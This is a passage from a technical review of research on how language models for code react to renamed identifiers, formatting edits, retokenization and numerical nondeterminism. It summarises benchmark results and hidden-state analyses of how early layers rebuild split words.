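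The completion task is closest to the tests by Li and colleagues, because both involve running the code the model writes. Shen and colleagues took problems from HumanEval, removed the English description and gave the model the function's first line and part of its body. The table shows the percentage of completed programs that passed their tests.

| Model | Original names | Similar words | Placeholders | Misleading names |
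|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Misleading names lowered scores by 11 to 29 percentage points. Placeholders lowered them by less than five points, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names. Misleading names, placeholders and similar words all change the tokens throughout the program, so a change of tokens alone would not explain why misleading names do so much more harm than the other two. It is less clear why similar words did worse than placeholders. Shen and colleagues suggest that a near-synonym may bring in associations of its own, but they did not test this.

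Placeholders reduced performance more in the other tasks. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at deciding whether a description fitted a program fell from 88.3 percent with the original names to 79.7 percent with placeholders and 67.9 percent with misleading names. This is partly to be expected, since a description is likely to share words with well-chosen names. In code search, CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, scored 0.93 with the original names, 0.73 with placeholders and 0.37 with misleading names, where the score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct program.

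### Evidence that models follow the wrong names

Shen and colleagues tested whether misleading names push models towards a particular wrong answer, since a drop in accuracy could also mean that strange names confuse them in a general way. They asked the models to choose which of two descriptions fitted the code, one of the actual program and one of the program that had supplied the misleading names.

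| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The three stronger models did as well, or almost as well, with placeholders as with the original names. With misleading names, they picked the description of the wrong program in about a quarter of cases. The meaning of the borrowed names can explain this pattern more easily than unfamiliar tokens can.

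In one completion, GPT-3.5-turbo made such an error on a function that calculates the mean absolute deviation of a list, which is the average distance of its numbers from their mean. The model completed the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. After the software renamed the function `even_odd_count` and a variable `even_count`, the model wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference, even though the lines it had been given still calculated a mean.

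Shen and colleagues also replaced one name at a time and scored the resulting summaries by how closely their wording matched a human-written one. Replacing a function's name gave the lowest average score, 16.8, compared with 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a variable. Function names had the largest effect even though they appeared only 1.1 times per program on average, compared with 3.3 times for parameters and 2.5 times for variables. This is probably because a function's name gives the most information about the program's purpose.

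Names mattered much less when the nearby code made the answer clear. In a further test, three models had to identify a variable's type, such as a number or a list, from code that revealed it. Across 317 variables, replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The test changed only one name in each program and many of the cases were easy, so the effects could still be larger in harder code.

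Warnings and worked examples in the prompt reduced the harm from misleading names, as did additional training on programs with placeholders, but none of these closed the gap. Shen and colleagues examined only the models' output, not their internals, so they offer only possible explanations. Renaming changes the model's input tokens, and training may teach models to rely heavily on names because names are usually accurate.

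Most of the models in *Face/Off* are old, but there is some evidence of a similar weakness in a newer one. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study in which Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed readable code from deliberately obscured code and kept wrong but plausible names.

### Predicting what a program returns

Names should matter least when a model predicts a program's output, because they don't affect how the program runs. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They used 37 complex programs from ClassEval, a set of Python classes with descriptive names, and 96 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged here over the four models.

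| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Misleading, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 81.1 | 87.2 |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Placeholders, such as `var1` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Strings of look-alike characters | 75.8 | 76.3 |

Here, misleading names did much less harm than in Face/Off, and look-alike strings did the most. Scores were 5.6 points lower on ClassEval and 7.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench with look-alike strings than with placeholders. Neither kind of name describes what the code does, so the form of a name can affect scores even when the name has no useful meaning. Tokenizers probably split look-alike strings into many arbitrary pieces, but the strings are also easy to mix up, and a model that confuses two variables will predict the wrong output. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

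Neutral placeholders keep a little information that random names lack. In *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, models performed worse with random names than with neutral ones. *CLARC* suggests that prefixes in the neutral names helped the models tell variables from functions.

Familiar names may also help a model recall a program it saw in training. Le and colleagues gave programs new inputs and counted how often a model predicted the output listed in the original dataset, which was now wrong. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick made this mistake nine times with the original names, five times with look-alike strings and three times with misleading names. These counts are small, but they suggest that good names help partly because the model recognizes the program.

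Removing descriptive names lowered the quality of code summaries more when the original names had revealed more about the code's purpose. Le and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade summaries from 0 to 100. Scores for GPT-4o's own summaries of ClassEval classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 after descriptive names were removed, while scores for its summaries of LiveCodeBench programs fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Variable names had a median length of about eight characters in ClassEval and two in LiveCodeBench, so the contest programs had few descriptive names to remove.

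### How much comes from splitting and how much from meaning

If splitting were the main problem, common names should do better than `var0`, because tokenizers are likely to keep common names whole. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind TokDrift, tested this in *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* They changed the variable names in a prompt's example code and measured how well four models then solved a programming task. In one version, they used names that are frequent in real code but unrelated to the variable's purpose.

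Models did worse with common but uninformative names than with `var0`, `var1` and so on in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-4o-mini, for example, solved 78.5 percent of Python contest problems when the prompt contained a correct solution with its original names. It solved 61.9 percent with `var0`-style names and 56.1 percent with common but unrelated names. When the solution kept its original names but had no indentation, the model solved 77.6 percent.

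Li, Chen and colleagues also had a model replace the names with concise but meaningful ones. On the contest problems, this changed the accuracy of three of the four models by less than one point and improved that of the fourth, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, by more than four. The new names kept most of the original meaning despite the different tokens. On tasks from real software repositories, however, all four models did worse with the concise names than with names like `var0`. The concise names were also less similar to the originals in these tasks, so they may have lost useful detail.

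When casing changes, the best available estimate is that names the tokenizer splits differently account for about 14 to 26 percent of the flips in the three large models that Li and colleagues analysed. The true share may be lower, because longer programs contain more edits. The remaining flips could come from different embeddings, the conventions that capitals signal, or a general instability that almost any edit would expose. Lost meaning can explain few of them, because the words stay the same.

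When renaming changes the words in a name, the change in meaning causes most of the drop in performance on tasks that depend on a program's purpose. In Face/Off, misleading names reduced performance far more than placeholders did, and they led the models towards one particular wrong answer. In output prediction, the form of the name accounts for a larger share of the drop, as the results with look-alike strings show. None of these studies measures exactly how much each factor contributes, because every new name changed both the text and the tokens.

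## Changing the tokens without changing the text

A rewrite such as `.factorial` → `. factorial` changes the text as well as its tokens, so a flipped answer may have a cause other than the tokenizer. The new style may be rare in the model's training code. A long answer may be so unstable that almost any change to the input could change it. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can also alter the output even when the input stays the same.

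Retokenization gives a model the same characters split into different tokens. Experiments show that this change alone can alter a model's answer. However, they used different tasks from those of Li and colleagues, so we can't tell from them how many flips in that study came from token boundaries.

### How common the edited styles are

Li and colleagues expected models to do worse when a rewrite replaces common code with rare code. To test this, they used GitHub search to count how often the original and edited forms appear for eight Java and seven Python spacing rules. GitHub is a main source of training code, but its search cannot handle every pattern, so the test leaves out their other spacing rules.

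The table gives each edited form's count as a percentage of the original form's count, along with the average accuracy change in percentage points.

| Edit | Java: frequency | Java: accuracy | Python: frequency | Python: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `).` → `) .` | 0.06% | −0.16 | – | – |
| `()` → `( )` | 0.14% | −1.09 | 0.09% | −0.72 |
| `);` → `) ;` | 0.57% | −0.07 | – | – |
| `[name` → `[ name` | – | – | 1.83% | −0.22 |
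| `):` → `) :` | – | – | 1.84% | −0.02 |
| `++)` → `++ )` | 2.90% | +0.16 | – | – |
| `))` → `) )` | 3.33% | −0.30 | 4.07% | −0.16 |
| `])` → `] )` | – | – | 3.81% | −0.24 |
| `(name` → `( name` | 3.84% | −0.36 | 2.76% | −0.40 |
| `.name` → `. name` | 16.22% | −1.15 | 37.94% | −0.62 |
| `.*` → `. *` | 21.35% | −0.37 | – | – |

The edited form is always rarer than the original, which fits the finding that every rule causes some flips. But rarity does not predict which rules lower accuracy the most. In Java, `( )` is 0.14 percent as common as `()`, and using it lowered accuracy by more than a point. A space between a closing bracket and a dot is rarer still, but it lowered accuracy by only 0.16 points. A space between a dot and a name is much more common than either, and it lowered accuracy as much as `( )` did.

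These figures do not support rarity as the cause of the losses. If rarity were the cause, an edit's frequency and its accuracy change would have a strong positive rank correlation. The correlation calculated from these figures is −0.45 for the Java rules and 0.07 for the Python rules, and with so few rules, neither value differs clearly from zero. The Java percentage for `. name` may be a misprint, since the published counts of 45.9 million and 175 million give 26 percent, but using 26 percent would not help the rarity explanation.

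The GitHub counts may not measure coding style very well, though. The pattern `. name` also matches the boundary between two English sentences, so many of its matches probably come from comments and documentation. Many matches for `. *` may come from Java comments that end with a full stop before the closing `*/`. Few programmers put a space after a dot in code, so `list. size()` could be as unfamiliar to a model as `( )`. The high count for `. name` is therefore weak evidence against the rarity explanation.

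The rare edits that barely changed accuracy are better evidence, although their gains and losses may have cancelled out. Some naming results also fit poorly. For example, Java programmers rarely use snake_case, but converting Java names to snake_case raised average accuracy by 0.19 points.

Rarity is also hard to separate from tokenization, because rare code tends to be split into more tokens. We cannot tell from string counts on GitHub whether the model has trouble with the unfamiliar style or with the way the code is split.

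### Rounding errors in greedy decoding

Even greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order in which the software running a language model adds numbers depends partly on how many prompts it processes together. A prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities alone than in a batch. If the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, this difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may change too.

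These differences often alter the text. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), processing prompts in groups of four instead of one at a time changed 104 of 150 outputs within 128 tokens. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a test of compressed models that use software tools, compared 180 pairs of runs with identical prompts and found identical output in only 100. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) obtained different outputs from the same model, prompt and hardware by switching between two 16-bit number formats.

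A different text can still be a correct answer, so the important measure is how often the test result changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. Its accuracy hardly varied with 32-bit numbers.

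*Exact on Paper* (2026) measured this noise for 3,380 graded answers. With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, the noise was exactly zero.

Li and colleagues avoided the main sources of rounding noise by processing one program at a time on one type of processor. Only the three large models used 16-bit numbers, and the extra spaces flipped 6.8 percent of their answers on average, compared with 9.0 percent for the six 32-bit models. If rounding caused most of the flips, the 16-bit models should have had a higher rate. The comparison is imperfect because larger models may have fewer cases where the top tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

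Li and colleagues report no repeat runs on unedited programs, which would have measured the noise directly. Their set-up still makes it unlikely that rounding errors caused more than a small share of the flips.

### How little it takes to change an answer

Numerical experiments can also show how unstable answers are in general. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in the key-value cache. *Exact on Paper* tested the effect of storing this cache as less precise 8-bit numbers. The prompts and their tokens stayed the same, and the software again added numbers in a fixed order.

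The less precise cache changed the text of 58 percent of the answers and flipped the grade of 3.91 percent (132 of 3,380), so about one in 15 of the changed answers received a different grade. Another 8-bit setting flipped the grade of 3.43 percent.

Style and tokenization can't explain these flips, because the input did not change. For comparison, the spacing rules of Li and colleagues flipped 8.29 percent of answers. The models and tasks differ, and an 8-bit cache may disturb a network more or less than an extra space does. Still, the comparison suggests that many of the flips after a formatting change could come from a general instability unrelated to formatting.

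Nearly half of the flips under the spacing rules were improvements, which is consistent with general instability, since that should cause changes in both directions. A style that simply made code harder to read should cause mostly losses. However, new token boundaries could also help on some programs and hurt on others, so the pattern does not rule out the tokenizer as the cause.

### Redundant parentheses in hardware code

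One edit that should make code clearer caused more flips than the extra spaces did. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) tested two models on writing assertions in SystemVerilog, a language for designing and checking digital circuits. Assertions are statements that a circuit must satisfy.

Each assertion had to give the full condition under which the code sets a signal to a value. Suppose the code sets `x` to `y` if `a` is true, and otherwise to `z` if `b` is true. The assertion for the second case must require that `b` is true and `a` is false.

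The test used 40 programs with 295 such cases. Aditi ran both models with greedy decoding, in versions compressed to 4 bits per parameter. A scoring program compared each condition with the correct one by checking every combination of true and false values. Aditi then repeated the test after three kinds of edit:

- reordering, as in `a && b` → `b && a`
- renaming signals to neutral names such as `id_000`
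- adding parentheses that leave the logic unchanged, as in `(a && b)` → `((a) && (b))`

| Model | Edit | Right before | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Reordering | 196 | 19 | 11 | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Renaming | 206 | 21 | 18 | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Parentheses | 206 | 45 | 12 | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Reordering | 149 | 24 | 38 | 16.1% |
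| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Renaming | 159 | 31 | 60 | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Parentheses | 159 | 43 | 31 | 27.0% |

The parentheses made 21.8 percent of Qwen's previously correct answers wrong, and 27.0 percent of DeepSeek's. These estimates are imprecise because the test used only 40 programs. The 95 percent intervals are 10.5 to 34.1 percent for Qwen and 17.1 to 36.9 percent for DeepSeek.

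The last column counts only how many of the originally correct answers became wrong. Li and colleagues count changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right across all 295 cases, which gives 19.3 percent for Qwen and 25.1 percent for DeepSeek. Both figures are more than twice the average for extra spaces.

Aditi read 30 of the answers that went from right to wrong under the three edits and found no scoring mistakes. In one kind of error, the code required two signals to both be false, but the model's condition required only that at least one be false.

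Aditi lists tokenization, learned habits of style, the prompt and the 4-bit compression as possible causes but does not choose between them. The experiment could not separate them, because the edits changed the text and its tokens together while the prompt and the compression stayed the same. Extra parentheses, for example, lengthen the input, change which punctuation marks share a token and produce a style that few people use. Testing the tokenizer alone would require changing the tokens without changing the text.

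### The same text in different pieces

Retokenization is possible because a vocabulary usually allows several segmentations of a string. A word of n letters has n − 1 places to cut it, so it has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations. The word "probable" has 128 if every piece is in the vocabulary.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 20 benchmarks with three models trained to follow instructions. In one version, they split the tokens of each prompt into smaller ones at random, and in the other, they split the prompt into single characters. The table shows the score with the new segmentation as a percentage of the original score, averaged over the benchmarks.

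| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen did surprisingly well for a model trained only on canonical segmentations. The other two models' performance fell further, and performance generally dropped as the tokens became smaller. All three models did better on questions with free-form answers than on multiple-choice questions. Zheng and colleagues found that the models wrote their answers in canonical tokens even when the prompt was not canonically tokenized. They suggest that a longer answer helps because it gives the model some canonically tokenized text to work from.

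Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right can also cancel out in these totals. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen's score fell from 87.3 to 81.2 with random segmentation. At least 6.1 percent of its answers must have flipped, and the share may be much higher. None of the 20 benchmarks involves writing a program, so the scores are little evidence of how segmentation affects code generation.

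### Where smaller pieces help

A model can perform better with a segmentation other than the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B to choose the correct description from four options for each of 4,800 pieces of code in six programming languages. Its accuracy rose from 68.6 to 82.9 percent when they split the input into single characters. Splitting the input the same way lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 24 points.

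Arithmetic improved even more. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with thousands separators, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. The new boundaries help because digits with the same place value line up. Why single characters help a model describe code is less clear, but Zheng and colleagues suggest that they give the model more direct access to spelling.

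The ability to handle unusual pieces appears during instruction tuning, when developers train a model on example requests and responses. Before it, models answered prompts split into single characters with garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear". They could already recognize the words, since Llama-3.1 8B could repeat words split into unusual pieces about 91 percent of the time before instruction tuning and 92 percent afterwards.

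Neither version of the model could reliably tell a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens from a misspelled one. With two options to choose from, they were right 48 and 56 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat unusual tokens as spelling mistakes. The untuned model continues in the same misspelled style, while the tuned model replies in normal prose.

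All nine models that Li and colleagues tested had received instruction tuning, so they probably share some of this tolerance.

### Retokenized programming problems

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) applied retokenization to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The main model was the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 7B. Each problem had a canonical prompt and 150 retokenized versions, 30 at each of five rates from 20 to 100 percent. The rate is the chance that the software tries a new segmentation for any given token. The model wrote one program for each version by greedy decoding.

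Jain and colleagues summarize the results with a measure called pass@retok(k). It is the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen segmentations leads to a program that passes the tests. If c of the n segmentations of a problem succeed, then:

pass@retok(k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if 15 of 151 segmentations succeed, the probability of at least one success is about 10 percent for one attempt and 66 percent for ten. The benchmark score is the average of this probability over all problems.

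Pass@retok rose with k, although greedy decoding would give the same program every time if segmentation made no difference. Rounding errors could cause some of the variation between attempts, but they would not explain why the model failed more often as the rate of retokenization increased. New token boundaries can therefore change whether a model's program works, even when every character of the prompt stays the same.

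The usual way to get several different answers is temperature sampling, which keeps the canonical prompt and chooses each output token at random according to its probability. With the same number of attempts, temperature sampling solved more HumanEval problems than retokenization did, but retokenization solved some that temperature sampling missed.

The gap was very small for Qwen3-8B and much larger for the Gemma and Pythia models. Stronger models generally remained stronger with retokenized prompts, which agrees with the results of Zheng and colleagues.

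Retokenization also changed the structure of the programs. To measure this, Jain and colleagues converted each program into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts are nested, and replaced names and values with neutral ones. They then cut each tree into small subtrees and compared programs in pairs:

distance = 1 − 2 × (shared subtrees) / (total subtrees in both programs)

If one program has 10 subtrees, the other has 14 and they share 6, the distance is 1 − (2 × 6)/(10 + 14) = 0.5. On most problems, retokenization produced more varied programs than temperature sampling. The correct programs were similarly varied under both methods, so much of the extra variety probably came from programs that failed.

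In a follow-up experiment, Jain and colleagues tried 256 segmentations for each of five HumanEval problems and found only 20 that led to a working program. Starting from these, they joined two neighbouring tokens at a time, keeping each change only if the new program still passed. This produced 459 more successful segmentations for three of the problems, but for the other two, every change made the program fail. On problems that a model rarely solves, joining two tokens can therefore turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.

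### Typos and token boundaries

Jain and colleagues also tested prompts with typos, in which a letter is doubled or replaced by one from a neighbouring key. Like formatting edits, typos change both the text and its tokens. On HumanEval, prompts with typos led to more solved problems than retokenized prompts for the same number of attempts, but fewer than temperature sampling.

Jain and colleagues conclude that typos make the outputs more diverse than new token boundaries do. They argue that if typos worked only by changing the tokens, the two methods should have performed about equally well, so a substantial part of the effect must come from the changed text. If the same is true of formatting edits, an added space or underscore could affect the answer in ways unrelated to where the tokenizer splits the text.

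However, the typos affected only the English description of each problem, while retokenization apparently covered the whole task, including the function's first line. Retokenization also left more problems nearly unsolvable for the model than the typos did. Prompts with typos may therefore have scored higher because they harmed the model's performance less, not because they led to more varied programs. The structural comparison could have helped settle this, but it covered only retokenization and temperature sampling.

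### Retokenized text in reinforcement learning

Token boundaries can also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens of successful answers more likely. The model may write "The" as two tokens, "T" and "he", where the tokenizer would produce one. If the training software receives only the text and tokenizes it again, it adjusts the probability of a token that the model did not choose.

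In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) measured how much splitting tokens without changing the text alters a single training update. Their main test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model learning three-digit addition. They calculated one update from eight answers with their original tokens and another from the same answers after splitting some tokens in two. They then compared the difference between these updates with the difference between updates from two separate sets of answers. A ratio of 1 means that splitting tokens changes the update as much as using different answers does.

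Splitting about one token in 25 gave a ratio of 0.556, and splitting a third of the tokens gave 0.945. The ratio also depended on position. With one split per answer, it was 0.715 when the split token was the earliest that could be split and 0.433 when it was the latest.

A small example from Dong and Qin shows why the updates differ. Suppose a model can write only aa, ab, ba or bb, and training adjusts the probability of ab. If each string is a single token, all four probabilities belong to one list, so the update also changes how likely ba is compared with bb:

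change in log(P(ba) / P(bb)) = λ × (P(bb) − P(ba))

The number λ is the size of the update. If each letter is a token instead, the probabilities for the letter after b form a separate list that an update for ab does not change, so the ratio of ba to bb stays the same. Dong and Qin prove that no update size makes the two versions match unless ba and bb are equally likely or the updates are zero. The proof does not extend to a neural network, which uses many of the same parameters for both segmentations.

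The effect may be small in practice. When Dong and Qin converted sampled answers to text and back, at most 0.08 percent of the tokens changed. They also ran 18 pairs of training runs on school maths problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens in one run of each pair. The run with the original tokens ended with higher accuracy in 14 pairs. Across all 18 pairs, its accuracy was an average of 1.6 points higher, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 3.8 points, which includes zero.

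These results concern training, so they cannot directly explain why a model answers differently after a program is edited. But they are consistent with the idea that what a model learns about a string split into tokens one way carries over only partly when the string is split another way.

### How many flips come from segmentation

The HumanEval results show that new token boundaries alone can flip an answer. But these results don't show how many of the flips found by Li and colleagues came from the boundaries. Retokenization usually split many tokens at once, while a narrow formatting rule may affect only a few. It also produced segmentations that the models had hardly seen in training, whereas an edited program still gets its canonical segmentation. Both differences probably make retokenization more disruptive than reformatting.

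Retokenization cannot make some of the token changes that reformatting can. For example, it cannot turn "factorial" into " factorial", because the second token contains a space that the original text lacks. The two tokens have different embeddings, so the tokenizer could affect the model's answer in a way that retokenization cannot reproduce.

The comparison of re-split names still gives the best numerical estimate, which is 14 to 26 percent of the flips under the naming rules and 7 to 15 percent under the spacing rules. The retokenization results make it more plausible that the new pieces caused these flips, but they do not rule out an effect of program length.

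The remaining flips have no clear cause. New token boundaries within punctuation may explain some of them, and general instability could explain many of the others. The two can also combine, since a new boundary may be the small change that flips an unstable answer. A better tokenizer would remove that change, but other small changes could still flip the answer just as easily.

A more direct test would retokenize the benchmark programs themselves. For example, a model could receive `.factorial` as "." and "factorial", with no added space. If the model's answer became correct, the new boundary would be enough to explain the flip. If the answer became correct only with the space, the cause would be either the changed text or the token with the leading space.

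## Where in the network the difference begins

Test results alone cannot show whether the tokenizer causes a flip, so Li and colleagues also compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the most accurate of the nine models, before and after each edit. They conclude that the problem starts in the early embeddings, where subword tokens fail to follow grammatical boundaries.

The difference measured at the embeddings appears with every edit that changes the tokens, including the roughly 94 percent of edits that left this model's test result unchanged. Finding where a difference leads to a wrong answer requires an intervention, an experiment that changes a hidden state and checks whether the output changes too. Li and colleagues did not run one, but other researchers have, using English words split into unusual pieces.

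### Similarity at each layer

For each edited place in a program, the software finds the run of subword tokens that covers it before and after the edit, and takes the hidden state of the last token in each run. For `.factorial`, that is the state at "ial" before the edit and at " factorial" after it. Each position receives information only from earlier positions, so only the last token in the run can hold information about all of it.

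Li and colleagues compare the two states, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

For both naming and spacing rules, the similarity is almost zero at the input. It rises in the middle layers, where it mostly levels off, then drops at the last layer.

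The low starting similarity is expected for any two different tokens, because long, unrelated vectors tend to be almost at right angles. With 4,096 numbers per vector, as in Llama 2 7B, the similarity of two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Trained embeddings are not random, but we can still infer little more from a value near zero than that the tokens differ.

The drop at the last layer cannot affect the answer. Later positions use a token's state as it enters each layer, so the model uses the state that leaves the last layer only to predict the next token. For a token in the middle of the prompt, the next token is already fixed, so the software discards the prediction.

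Li and colleagues relate the higher similarity in the middle layers to information bottleneck theory, which holds that these layers keep a compressed version of the meaning. The rise in similarity fits that theory, but it could also have simpler causes. The code around the edit is the same in both versions, so both states take in much of the same context. Both states also contribute to predicting the next token, which is often the same.

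It is also hard to say how similar two states must be to count as equivalent. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split English words that the Llama 2 7B tokenizer normally keeps whole, then compared the state at the last piece with the state at the whole word, two layers before the end of the model. In the fifth of splits with the lowest similarity, the average was still 0.65, yet the model predicted the same next token as for the whole word in only 24 percent of cases. In the top fifth, the average was 0.97 and the predictions matched in 78 percent of cases. Li and colleagues describe no comparison with unrelated tokens that would help interpret the similarities in their own model.

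### Two spacing rules with low similarity

Under two spacing rules, the similarity stays low even in the middle layers. One adds a space inside an empty pair of brackets, as in `( )`, and the other between a closing bracket and a dot, as in `) .`. Li and colleagues infer that the model treats the two versions as different in meaning, and they state that models are most sensitive to these two rules.

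The behavioural results support this only for the empty brackets. Apart from the two broad rules, the three rules with the highest average sensitivity are those that add a space after a dot, inside empty brackets, or before a semicolon. The rule for `) .` is not among them and hardly changed average Java accuracy.

The match is no better for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B itself. Its Java accuracy was the same with and without the space in `) .`, although gains and losses may have cancelled out. Its accuracy fell most with a space before a semicolon in Java and a space between `]` and `)` in Python. Li and colleagues do not single out either rule for low similarity.

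The rarity of the edited forms fits the pattern better. Of those with GitHub counts, `) .` and `( )` are by far the rarest compared with their originals. A model that has hardly ever seen `) .` in training may not have learned to process it like `).`. With only two such rules, this could be a coincidence. But if rarity is the explanation, a state can remain unusual through the middle of the network without making the answer worse.

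### What the t-SNE plots can show

Li and colleagues also subtracted the middle-layer state before each edit from the state after it, and plotted the differences with t-SNE. This method turns each long vector into a point on a two-dimensional plot and tries to keep close neighbours together. The naming and spacing edits form clearly separate groups, and the individual rules within each group are also distinguishable. The plots leave out the two broad spacing rules, which overlap with the others.

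The plots show that the middle layer still carries information about which edit someone made. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the layer's states represent meaning well. But the edits do not change what the program does, so if the states held only the program's meaning, the edits would not change them and there would be no differences to group.

Some grouping would appear even without processing by the network. If a rule always replaces the token "()" with "(" and " )", the difference between the embeddings of the last tokens is the same vector each time. The difference between the two programming languages could also separate some groups, because all six naming rules and 12 of the 16 spacing rules in the plots apply to only one language.

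The distance between two groups on a t-SNE map is also not a reliable measure of how far apart they are in the network, and a large shift in the hidden state need not affect the answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the hidden states could help reduce the effect of token changes, but they did not test a correction. One could be tested by subtracting the shift that a rule typically causes from the hidden state and running the tests again.

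### How early layers rebuild words

Most of what is known about how networks combine tokens comes from studying ordinary words. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "detokenization" in 2022 for how early layers turn several tokens into a representation of one word or phrase.

In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested how these two parts rebuild a word from its pieces, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They took words from Wikipedia text that are normally a single token and split them into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which token's embedding was closest to the hidden state of the last piece.

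From layer 8 on, the closest embedding was usually that of the original word. The success rate peaked at over 80 percent in layer 15 and then declined, possibly because the later layers prepare the prediction of the next token. When typos split the words instead of artificial splits, the peak was only about 40 percent.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own, so Kaplan and colleagues tested them differently. They inserted the hidden state of a word's last piece into a new prompt, where the model's task was to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in up to 64 percent of cases. For 22.6 percent of words, no layer's state produced the whole word.

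The attention weights suggest how the model combines the tokens of a split word. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attended strongly to the token before it. In later layers, that attention weight fell by up to about 90 percent.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied a more extreme case, in which the model receives every character as a separate token. They converted the hidden states at each layer into their five closest vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the text's normal tokens appeared anywhere among them:

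recovery score = (normal tokens found) / (distinct normal tokens in the text)

The next table gives the highest score at any layer for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, together with each model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Change with single characters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
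| Llama-3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost far less accuracy, so the highest recovery score is a poor guide to which model families lose less accuracy. How early a model recovers tokens seems to matter more. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger models recovered more tokens in the early layers and also lost less accuracy.

Longer tokens were harder to recover, especially for Qwen, which scored 0.86 on tokens of two characters and 0.39 on tokens of five or more. This may matter for code, where descriptive names are often long.

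### Interventions on split words

A recognizable word in a hidden state could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B for the capitals of countries, with each country's name split into two pieces. The model answered 88 percent correctly. When they deleted the feed-forward outputs that matched the country's name, found in about 5 percent of layers, accuracy fell to 41 percent. Deleting the same number of outputs at random lowered it only to 74 percent.

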